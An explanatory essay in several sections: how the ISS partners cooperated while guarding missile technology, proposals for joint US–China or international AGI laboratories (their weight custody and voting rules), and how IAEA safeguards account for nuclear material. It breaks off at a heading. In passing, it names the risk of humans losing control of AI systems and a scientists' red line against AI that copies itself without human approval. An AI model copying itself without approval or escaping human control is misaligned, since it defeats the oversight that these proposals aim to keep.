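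Russia gave up business with India in return. In 1991 it had agreed to supply India with rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen, and the United States objected that the technology could help India build missiles. Indian scientists replied that nobody had ever put such an engine in a ballistic missile, because fuelling it takes too long. India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* reports that Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian Space Agency, told a parliamentary hearing that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million. Russia dropped the transfer of technology but still sold India finished engines. India developed its own engine, which first flew successfully in 2014.

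The Congressional Research Service (2000), which advises the US Congress, considered the link to missile controls a significant factor in reaching the space agreements with Russia. It is less clear whether the policy kept missile technology from spreading. Logsdon and Millar asked ten specialists on Russia and security in December 2000. One thought that Western contracts had kept missile specialists from emigrating and moved the leading manufacturers towards civilian work. The same specialist also noted deals with Iraq and Iran in the 1990s, and saw a continuing struggle between the two tendencies. This is informed opinion, and nobody can know what the engineers would have done without the station.

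American leverage also weakened over time. In 2000 Congress barred most NASA payments to Russia for the station unless the president could certify that Russia was not helping Iran acquire missiles and other weapons. By 2005 the Shuttle was due to retire and NASA needed seats on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft, so Congress made an exception.

### Joining hardware without sharing designs

Traces of atmosphere slow the station down, so it needs regular pushes to stay in orbit. Russian engines and Progress cargo craft were to provide most of these pushes, while American solar arrays supplied most of the power. Some of this mutual dependence was unplanned. The memorandum lists a Russian power platform that would have produced an average of 19 kilowatts, compared with 75 from the American arrays. Russia never launched it, so the Russian segment has drawn on American power instead.

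The Office of Technology Assessment had warned that relying on Russia for essential parts of the station posed "unprecedented programmatic and political risks." The delays it feared happened. The Zvezda service module, the first module that Russia paid for, reached orbit in July 2000, although the memorandum had scheduled it for December 1998. But the Russian contribution also kept the station accessible to crews. Astronauts could reach it only on Soyuz while NASA grounded the Shuttle after the Columbia disaster of 2003, and again from the Shuttle's retirement in 2011 until SpaceX began to carry crews in 2020.

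Engineers who depend on each other this much must exchange information, and some of it was information their governments wanted to protect. Article 19 of the agreement, as printed in the Parliament of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), deals with this by sorting technical data according to purpose:

- Partners normally pass on without restriction the data they need to connect the modules and operate them safely.
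- If safety or integration requires detailed design or manufacturing data, the owner hands it over but may mark it. The mark can limit its use to the station and forbid the recipient to pass it on.
- Partners mark goods and data under export control in the same way.
- Classified material changes hands only if both sides agree.

Nothing in the article obliges a partner to break its own export laws.

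The data in the first group goes into interface control documents, which NASA and the Russian agency write and sign together. These documents specify what each piece of equipment must do where it connects to another. For instance, the American power system runs at about 120 volts and the Russian one at 28, so converters sit between them. Engineers on both sides have to agree on the voltage, the load and the connector, but they do not have to know how the other country makes its solar cells or computers. A board chaired by NASA controls changes to these documents, so neither side can alter its half of a connection without the other knowing.

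This method works less well when something inside a module breaks. Zvezda has been leaking air since 2019, according to *俄美制定联合计划，国际空间站运行拟于2030年底结束* (Hao, 2026). NASA's inspector general reported in 2024 that NASA and Roscosmos had not agreed at what point the leak would become too dangerous. In June 2026, while the agencies disagreed over how to patch one of the leaks, NASA told its astronauts to prepare for a possible evacuation, according to *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (The Moscow Times, 2026). A document about how two modules connect does little to explain a crack inside one of them. NASA also has no authority to decide how a Russian module is repaired, even though its own astronauts would lose air too.

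### China and the Wolf Amendment

The United States never offered China the arrangement it made with Russia. An outside country can use a station laboratory only if all the partners consent, so an American objection was enough to keep China out. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American missile and nuclear secrets, and around that time Congress was tightening controls on satellite exports.

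In 2011 Congress turned the policy into law. The Wolf Amendment, named after Congressman Frank Wolf, who chaired NASA's funding subcommittee, bars the agency from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies. Congress has repeated the ban in later spending laws, and newer versions allow an exception if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that a project carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involves no officials implicated in human rights abuses. NASA used the exception in 2023 so that American scientists could apply to study rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back from the Moon.

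China finished building its own three-module station, Tiangong, in 2022. The Chinese government had made a station the goal of its crewed programme in 1992, long before the amendment that opponents sometimes blame for Tiangong. It had also bought spacecraft technology from Russia in the 1990s, while Russia was joining the ISS. The amendment may well have kept some NASA know-how out of Chinese hands, but it did not stop China from building a station, and it left the United States with no part in Tiangong.

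The reasoning of 1993 would have been hard to apply to China in any case, because China could pay its own engineers. Russia was broke and had skills to sell, so the United States could offer it wages in exchange for restraint.

### The war in Ukraine and the retirement plan

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and the United States announced sanctions, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, asked publicly who would keep the station from falling on America or Europe. In July his successor announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024. But the same month NASA and Roscosmos agreed to exchange seats, with an American flying on a Soyuz and a Russian flying on a SpaceX capsule. If one type of spacecraft had to stop flying, each country would still have someone on the station who could operate its segment. In 2023 the Russian government approved flights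 until 2028.

Other joint projects did not survive. In 2022 ESA ended its cooperation with Russia on a Mars rover that was almost ready to launch, and Russia withdrew its staff from Europe's launch site in French Guiana. Like the ISS, these projects were scientific or commercial and had taken years to build. The difference was that ESA could store the rover, while suddenly ending cooperation on the ISS would have endangered both countries' crews.

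The station's planned retirement date has moved several times. In August 2025 Dmitry Bakanov, the head of Roscosmos, said that he and American officials had agreed on 2028. By May 2026 the other partners had decided on 2030, according to TASS's *ISS partners decide to extend station operations until 2030*, and in July Bakanov announced that Russia had agreed to the same date. The office of Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, described a joint programme to end flights in late 2030. In late October Manturov told the upper house of parliament that Russia was discussing an extension to 2032 with its partners, according to Sputnik's *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026).

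Even retiring the station requires cooperation. NASA intends to steer it into a remote part of the Pacific. TASS's *Roscosmos, NASA define strategy for safe deorbiting of ISS* describes a joint strategy that covers software, procedures and legal questions. The agencies plan to confirm the strategy in a bilateral agreement.

No shared station will replace the International Space Station. Russia plans to start launching its own in 2028. NASA has put more than $400 million into privately owned stations and hopes to buy time on them as a customer, according to The Independent's *NASA will close the International Space Station after three decades. Here's why*. In July 2026, American and Russian officials discussed common technical standards for their future stations and how crews might help each other in an emergency. The two countries may therefore keep compatible interfaces without a joint laboratory.

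### Conditions of success

The partnership has lasted mainly because no partner could run the station alone. The best evidence is that the same governments ended other joint space projects within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 but kept the station running. Their dependence was never absolute, since Russia had run Mir without help and China later showed that a single country could build a modern station. But in 1993 Russia could not afford to continue alone, and NASA could not persuade Congress to pay for a station without partners. The partners have also come to depend on each other less, now that American spacecraft can carry crews and raise the station's orbit. They are planning separate stations, as one would expect if need had held them together more than friendship.

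The low military value of the station's results also helped. Its crews have carried out more than 4,000 experiments, on subjects such as growing protein crystals for cancer drugs and making artificial retinas, and researchers have published more than 4,400 papers about them. No partner needed to worry much about a rival reading those papers. But the rockets and guidance systems were close enough to missile technology to prompt the export rules, the pressure on Russia over India, and the exclusion of China. The partners could still work with Russia because they could share the results while keeping the sensitive equipment behind an interface.

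Public money made the rest of the arrangement possible. Space agencies could barter, waive their claims and tolerate long delays because they had no shareholders, and governments paid for diplomatic benefits that no company could have sold. But public money was unreliable. The American station survived by only one vote, and Russian funding shortfalls delayed the Zvezda module. Private firms worked on the station from the start as contractors, while governments owned the modules and decided who could use them.

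Finally, the station cannot be copied. A partner that leaves loses its place in the laboratory and could take at most a module or two. Partners could therefore host a rival's astronauts for months without fearing that they would take the whole asset home. Knowledge of how to build stations did spread, as China's purchases from Russia show, but a country with that knowledge still had to manufacture and launch the modules. China launched its first small test laboratory in 2011 and took another eleven years to complete Tiangong.

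## Proposals for a joint AI laboratory

The space station gave the United States a way to work with a rival it would otherwise have had to fear. Several writers want a joint AI laboratory to do the same. They worry about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in such a race between the United States and China. Either country could lose. Fear of losing could start a war, especially since AI is hard to count and each side may misjudge the other's strength. Both countries could also neglect safety until humans lose control of the AI systems. If the two countries built AGI together, they would have less reason to hurry.

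### The main designs

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one. They call the result OpenSeek, after OpenAI and DeepSeek. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out an "Intelsat for AGI", a mostly Western project named after a satellite consortium of the 1960s. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want one body to be the only one in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AI to private companies and let the whole world buy shares in them.

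| Design | Members | Who holds the weights | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeek | United States and China | Each country gets its own version of a shared model | Both governments | No voting rules proposed |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founding states; others can buy in | The founders, in encrypted parts | Members, in proportion to their shares | Members, by share; the United States has 52% |
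| MAGIC | Any state that signs the treaty | The laboratory, on isolated networks | Member states | Member states |
| Open global investment | Investors anywhere, including governments | One or more companies | Shareholders | Shareholders, under the host country's laws |

Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because a country that gives up frontier AI also loses its medical and economic benefits, whereas giving up missiles frees money for schools and hospitals. They propose sharing instead, since a model costs almost nothing to copy. If the leader always shared its best model, neither country could get ahead, but either could promise to share and keep a better model hidden. They therefore want the joint laboratory to be the best in the world, with the highest pay and the most chips, so that neither government would expect to do better alone. The two countries would also divide the compute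 for inference about equally, because a model is of little use to a country that cannot run it.

The original Intelsat is an example of a leading country sharing a project while keeping control of it. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 to own a worldwide satellite network. Votes followed expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 percent, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 percent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of partners with 12.5 percent of the vote. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.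 The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent.

The founders of the AGI version would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and Forethought chose the other four for their place in the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder despite its chip industry, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join as an ordinary member. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need its approval for any other run above 10^27 FLOP, about twice the size of the Grok 4 run. Countries outside the project that respected the same limit would receive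 a share of the profits and access to some models. Forethought describes the plan as a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

MAGIC would set a much lower limit. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10^24 FLOP, which a developer could reach in 100 days with about 290 H100s. The laboratory's scientists would work in a guarded building, perhaps in Singapore, on computers not connected to the internet. They would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe, and would build more capable models only if that worked. In *Taking control* (2023), which restates the proposal, world leaders and AI experts would decide when it is safe to go further.

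"CERN for AI" is a loose label, taken from the particle physics laboratory that European states run near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI*, from the European think tank CFG, proposes an EU body with €30–35 billion for its first three years, funded by the EU, its member states, private partners, technology licences and renting out spare computers. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* puts the hardware at about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. The European Commission adopted the name in February 2025 when it announced €200 billion of AI investment, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*. In response, the AI professors Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens argue in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) that scattered computing centres are not enough and Europe needs a single research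 centre. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* has a similar aim for a wider group of "bridge powers", which would pool the first and largest stage of training. These are plans for friendly countries to catch up with the leaders, so they are poor evidence of whether rivals could work together.

Bostrom calls his own model "basically the status quo" and does not hold it with much conviction. In its fullest version, one American company builds AGI, and foreign governments, even hostile ones, may each own up to about 20 percent of it. Anyone could buy shares with one vote each, but shares with ten or a thousand votes might go only to founders and to citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. The US government would promise not to nationalise the company. The company could put some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the US broke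 that promise. Company law already exists, so this would be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation. But Bostrom accepts that owning a stake would not, at present, persuade America's rivals to give up their AI projects.

### What a departing partner could take

Unlike a partner that left the space station, a partner that left a joint AI laboratory could take a complete copy of the AI system it had helped build, and its engineers would still know how to build the next one.

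Goldstein and Salib treat copying as an advantage, since neither side can steal what both already have. That holds for the finished model, but either country could secretly keep training its copy. To trust OpenSeek, each government would have to know that the other had no better laboratory elsewhere. A treaty limiting AI would require the same checks, so the joint laboratory does not remove the need for verification.

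Forethought proposes splitting custody of the model weights. The project would encrypt them and give each founder a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so the United States would need five others and any four could block decryption. All the founders would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

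Split custody would protect a stored model well, but it would do much less for a model in use, because a chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them at any practical speed. During training and inference, readable weights would exist inside buildings that one country's police and soldiers could enter. The switches could shut those buildings down but could not retrieve a copy that someone had already made. Forethought itself includes the scheme only "if technically feasible". Split custody would make theft slower and more visible, which would be of some use among allies. It would probably not be enough between the United States and China, whose governments would have to plan for the worst.

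The station's partners could also publish their experiments while keeping sensitive technology behind an interface. Results and technology are harder to separate in AI, because the finished model is both the result that everyone wants and the technology that a government would want to protect. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital to repair its systems or an army to attack someone else's. Intelsat dealt with this problem by excluding military work. Armed forces launched their own classified satellites, and American export rules made it hard for the consortium to obtain technical information from those programmes. An AI laboratory could not make the same division, because a general-purpose model has no separate civilian version to share.

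### Why the leader would share

The United States and China do not need each other's AI the way NASA and Russia needed each other in 1993. American companies own so much more compute than Chinese ones that dividing all of it equally, in the spirit of OpenSeek, would take away nearly half of what the United States has. President Trump rejected joint development in September 2026, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

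Intelsat is the best counterexample, because the United States was far ahead in communications satellites and decided to share them before any ally had put much pressure on it. It wanted a victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory. But it shared the technology with allies, while the Soviet Union stayed outside and set up a small rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat is therefore decent evidence that a Western AI project could work, but weak evidence for a project that includes China.

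America's allies have more leverage now than they did then. Forethought suggests that countries that supply chipmaking equipment, such as the Netherlands, could threaten to withhold it if the United States insisted on building AGI alone. China could not use chips to make a similar threat.

Fear might lead the two governments to cooperate even if neither needs the other's help. If both believed that a race would end with neither in control, even the leader would gain by stopping it. Forethought thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. But leaders who expected one would also see a much greater advantage in getting there first, so this belief could just as easily speed up the race.

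Any project would also have to include the AI companies, which, unlike the space station's contractors, own nearly all the hardware and employ most of the leading researchers. OpenAI, one of OpenSeek's two namesakes, restricts access to its products in China, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), although it has also called for cooperation with China on safety. Governments could hire these firms, as Intelsat hired satellite makers, but Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, several times ESA's estimate for the space station. The main practical advantage of Bostrom's model is that private investors would pay most of this cost.

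### Monopoly and the concentration of power

MAGIC would address many of these problems by forbidding everyone else to build advanced AI. A partner that left with the model weights could not lawfully improve them, and the laboratory, having no competitors, could stop whenever a model looked dangerous. Forethought wants at least a temporary monopoly for the same reason, and thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable.

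The argument for a joint laboratory depends mostly on a ban on competing projects. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a joint laboratory would do much for safety only if governments also paused and merged all the companies, which they probably would not do. It recommends a treaty with red lines first and an inspectorate next. Bostrom also points out that neither a CERN nor an Intelsat for AGI would stop competing projects unless states separately agreed to ban them. It seems right to put the ban first, because states that could enforce it would already have removed most of the pressure to race, and could then decide whether they wanted a laboratory.

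The laboratory might still help persuade countries to accept the ban. A country with no hope of winning the race would give up little by signing and would get a share of the laboratory's benefits, which Hausenloy and colleagues consider a core incentive to join. China and the United States would have to give up far more.

A monopoly on AGI would also put extraordinary power in one institution. Forethought counts this among its main hesitations, at least when comparing the project with well-regulated private companies. An international project would spread power more widely than one run by the US government alone, but how much more would depend on the voting rules. In Forethought's summary, major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The attached draft treaty leaves out the second condition. It also lets companies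 buy some of the 23 percent of shares on sale to newcomers, but without votes. If companies bought all of these shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percent, or just over two-thirds. It could then make every major decision alone if only voting shares counted.

A drafter could fix this in a sentence, but the timing is harder to fix. Intelsat's members renegotiated after a few years, when the Americans' partners expected to be in a stronger position. Forethought's treaty would postpone the permanent arrangements for up to five years after the project builds AGI, or until 2045 if that comes sooner. By then, whoever controlled the data centres might have little reason to compromise.

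Bostrom argues that wide shareholding would spread power better than nationalisation. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when a single person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, and the world's present ownership of shares perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Shareholding would therefore be more equal than nationalisation but still extremely unequal, and most people in poor countries would have almost no say under either plan.

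### Sharing safety research instead

Rivals could also work together only on making AI safer, without jointly building a powerful model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that this also has risks. Safety research can make models more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful. A rival may gain more from the work than the leader does. Some tests, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, draw on secret knowledge about weapons. And a partner could hide a back door in software that both sides use.

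Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be the best areas for rivals to cooperate on. One reason, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), is that every country benefits when the others adopt the same verification technology. Cold War rivals did similar work. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests. In the early 1960s, the United States had also shared basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

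This is the most realistic form of joint laboratory, though it would not stop the AI race. Chatham House, a London policy institute, notes that a CERN-like body studying the safety of frontier models would need privileged access to them, which companies would have to grant. A laboratory for verification tools would be easier to set up, because researchers could develop many of the tools on models that anyone can download.

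American and Chinese researchers already work together more than those of any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of these papers have no foreign author. A conference in Singapore in April 2025 led to the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of priorities for safety research. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), the consensus had 88 signatories from 11 countries, including researchers from China.

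Other experts meet regularly. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading scientists from China and the West since October 2023. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines, including AI that copies itself without human approval and AI that helps develop weapons. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It had reached its fourteenth round by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Private foundations have paid for it, which helped it survive a trade war and two changes of American president.

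MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The dialogue's participants also wrote a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, so that negotiators can at least tell when they mean different things by the same word.

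But China Focus finds that nobody has a way to get those definitions into the work of NIST, the US standards agency, and that the Americans who attend such dialogues are a separate group from those who advise Congress on competition with China. Chinese institutes, by contrast, are close enough to the state to influence policy, but their Western colleagues cannot always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving a personal judgement or the government's position.

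## IAEA safeguards: how inspectors account for nuclear material

Whether governments build AI together or only agree to limit it, each needs a way to check what the others are doing. The IAEA has been checking nuclear material since its first inspection in 1962. Its safeguards system works much like an audit. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, and inspectors compare its records with the material actually present.

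Mined uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to about 5 percent or less. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as highly enriched uranium, which a state could use in a bomb. The other material a state could use is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel while the reactor runs. A reprocessing plant can separate it chemically from the used fuel.

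### A bargain with five exceptions

The agency's founding statute took effect in July 1957 and gave it the jobs of spreading the benefits of atomic energy and ensuring, as far as it could, that nobody used its help for military purposes. The same agency got both jobs because a country that learns to make reactor fuel also learns much of what it needs to make weapons material. The agency's 1965 safeguards rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), describe the two technologies as "closely coupled."

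At first the agency could inspect only what it had helped to supply or states had asked it to inspect. Its 1961 rules covered only reactors that produced less than 100 megawatts of heat. Between 1964 and 1968 its governing body, the Board of Governors, extended the rules to large reactors and to plants that make or reprocess fuel. But a country could still put one reactor under safeguards and run another without them.

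The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) closed that gap for most of the world. It opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, the treaty affirms their right to nuclear energy, and every member agrees to share equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The members with nuclear weapons promise not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

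The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five members qualify: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of them has to accept inspections. This is partly logical, because safeguards exist to show that material has not gone into weapons, and these states may lawfully use it for weapons. But the cutoff date was also a concession to states that already had nuclear arsenals and were not going to give them up.

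In 1967, while the treaty was still under negotiation, Japan and the members of the European Community without nuclear weapons opposed the exemption, according to the US Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. States without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage against American or British competitors. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) gives this worry as one reason why each of the five later made a "voluntary offer" to accept some safeguards.

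Under these offers, each state gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The state may later withdraw material from safeguards on agreed terms. The American offer took effect in December 1980. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at only ten selected facilities across all five countries, according to a table by JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency.

The United States and China, the two countries that an AI agreement would most need to cover, are therefore among those that the IAEA inspects least. Nearly all of the agency's experience comes from states that have promised to do without the weapon in question. (India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and inspectors there see only the particular items that each government has agreed to submit.)

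### The standard agreement and the Additional Protocol

Each state signs its own safeguards agreement with the agency. The model for NPT members is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It requires the state to run a national accounting system, report all its nuclear material and let inspectors check those reports. The agreement legally covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, but routine inspections are limited to agreed points in declared facilities. Inspectors can therefore notice material going missing from a known plant, but they are badly placed to find an undeclared one.

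After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered an Iraqi weapons programme that yearly inspections had almost entirely missed, and the agency set out to widen its powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which a state can add to its existing agreement.

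| | Standard agreement (INFCIRC/153) | Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To detect the loss of declared material | To detect hidden material and activities |
| What the state reports | Its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it | Also fuel-related research, uranium mines, buildings on nuclear sites, and the manufacture and export of certain equipment |
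| Where inspectors can go | Agreed points in declared facilities | Also anywhere on a nuclear site, and to other places if they have a question to resolve |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%; otherwise a week | 24 hours; normally two for another building on a site they are already visiting |
| Who must accept it | NPT members without nuclear weapons | Nobody; it is voluntary |

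The standard agreement also gives the agency some stronger powers, which it uses less often. It can make some routine inspections without notice, and it can ask for a special inspection of places outside the agreed points if the state's explanations do not satisfy it. Such an inspection normally requires the state's consent, which a state with something to hide has good reason to refuse.

Under the protocol, however, the agency may not mechanically check every declaration. If a place holds trade secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb, the state can ask for "managed access" and, for example, cover a machine before the visit. Inspectors must still be able to do enough to give credible assurance that the place contains nothing undeclared.

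Inspectors already work under a similar compromise at plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges, whose design is secret. They do much of their work outside the halls where the centrifuges run. But they can enter the halls a limited number of times, at short notice, to look around, take samples and check that nobody is enriching uranium beyond the declared level.

By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, but 47 of them had no Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). About half of the 191 have little or no nuclear material and use a lighter arrangement, the small quantities protocol, which in its original form suspends inspections and most reporting. The Board recognised this weakness in 2005, but twenty years later 13 states were still using the original form, and the agency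 had stopped drawing any conclusion about them.

### How much material matters, and how soon

Inspectors cannot track every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA uses a measure called a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This amount allows for material a bomb maker would lose in processing, so it differs from the critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

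Inspectors also need to notice a loss before the state can turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA's glossary gives estimates of how long a state would need to convert each material into metal parts for a bomb. The timeliness goal is the maximum time that the loss of a significant quantity should go undetected.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
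| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, fresh | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20%, including natural | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA (2025) cited the one-month goal to Iran in July 2025. The goal is longer than the conversion time for metal, so a state with everything ready could remove highly enriched uranium metal the day after an inspection and finish shaping it almost three weeks before the month ended.

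That is close to the worst case, though. The conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, practised on substitute materials, and made and tested every other part of the bomb. They also leave out transport and final assembly. Inspectors would have more time if the state still had to do any of this.

### From blueprints to a list of stock

Under the current rule, a state must send the agency design information for a plant as soon as it decides to build the plant or to authorise construction. Before the Board changed the rule in 1992, a state could wait until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. The forms the state submits describe the plant's layout and equipment, where nuclear material will be kept, and how it will move. Inspectors then visit to confirm that the finished plant matches the forms, and they can return to check again until the agency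 has verified that the plant is decommissioned.

The agency uses the design to divide the plant into material balance areas, zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. It also chooses where to measure. If a company wants to keep one step of its process secret, the state can ask for a separate zone around that step. Inspectors can then account for what goes in and comes out without studying the step itself.

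The state declares all its nuclear material in an initial report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. It then has 30 days after each month to report that month's receipts, shipments and other changes. The operator takes stock of all the nuclear material in the plant, usually once a year, and the state sends the agency an itemised list. Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records. The agency also matches shipments with receipts, so an export that one country reports should appear as an import in another country's reports.

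Next, inspectors check the material itself. They count items, read labels and weigh some containers. They can use radiation detectors to examine a container without opening it. For a more exact result, they take a small sample for analysis at the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria, where one method needs only 40 milligrams of uranium. A quick radiation reading can show that a container is empty or full of something else, but detecting the removal of 1 percent of the contents may require laboratory analysis.

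Two plants could also lend each other material so that inspectors count it twice. Inspectors can counter this by visiting both plants at the same time. At plants that make reactor fuel, they can instead come on random dates at short notice. The operator sends details of each day's receipts, stock and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox before learning whether inspectors will visit, so it cannot adjust the figures for them.

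### The balance equation and measurement error

At the end of each period, usually about a year, inspectors and operators calculate the material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For reactor fuel, the amount of material unaccounted for should be zero, because the fuel comes in separate, identifiable assemblies that are each either there or missing. AI chips are also separate items. But in plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, the amount is rarely zero, because some material sticks to the inside of pipes and every measurement has an error.

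Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 104 kg. The plant cannot account for 100 + 800 − 790 − 104 = 6 kg, three-quarters of a significant quantity. The inspectors have to decide whether measurement error could explain the difference.

The IAEA publishes the errors it expects at each type of plant, as a standard deviation relative to the amount of material handled. The standard deviation measures how far results typically spread around the true value. It is 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 percent for making plutonium fuel, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 percent for waste stores. For 800 kg of plutonium at a reprocessing plant, 1 percent is 8 kg, so a gap of 6 kg is not unusual.

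Inspectors typically treat a gap as significant when it exceeds two or three standard deviations, because a lower threshold would cause too many false alarms. In the example, a threshold of two standard deviations is 16 kg. If someone had taken 8 kg, the calculated gap would exceed 16 kg only about 16 percent of the time, so the balance alone would not reveal the theft in five years out of six. At a plant ten times as large, one standard deviation would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

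Drawing up the balance more often helps. With about 67 kg passing through the plant each month, and ignoring the stock that stays there, a monthly balance would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 kg. A sudden loss of 8 kg would be obvious, but if the state took 0.7 kg a month for a year, each month's loss would look like ordinary measurement error.

Inspectors can add up the monthly gaps, and if the errors are random they will partly cancel out, making the theft easier to see. But some errors are systematic, such as those from a badly calibrated scale that is off by the same amount every time, and for these, twelve months of readings are no better than one month's. An operator can also record missing material as waste, which is hard to measure accurately, and inspectors will discover this only if they check the waste.

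Plants that handle a lot of plutonium get far more inspection than reactors. The standard agreement caps routine inspection of a reactor at 50 person-days a year (a person-day is a visit of up to eight hours by one inspector). For a plant that handles large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the cap is at least 450, and inspectors may be there continuously. Even so, inspectors cannot tell from the accounts alone whether one bomb's worth of plutonium is missing from a big reprocessing plant.

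### How many containers to check

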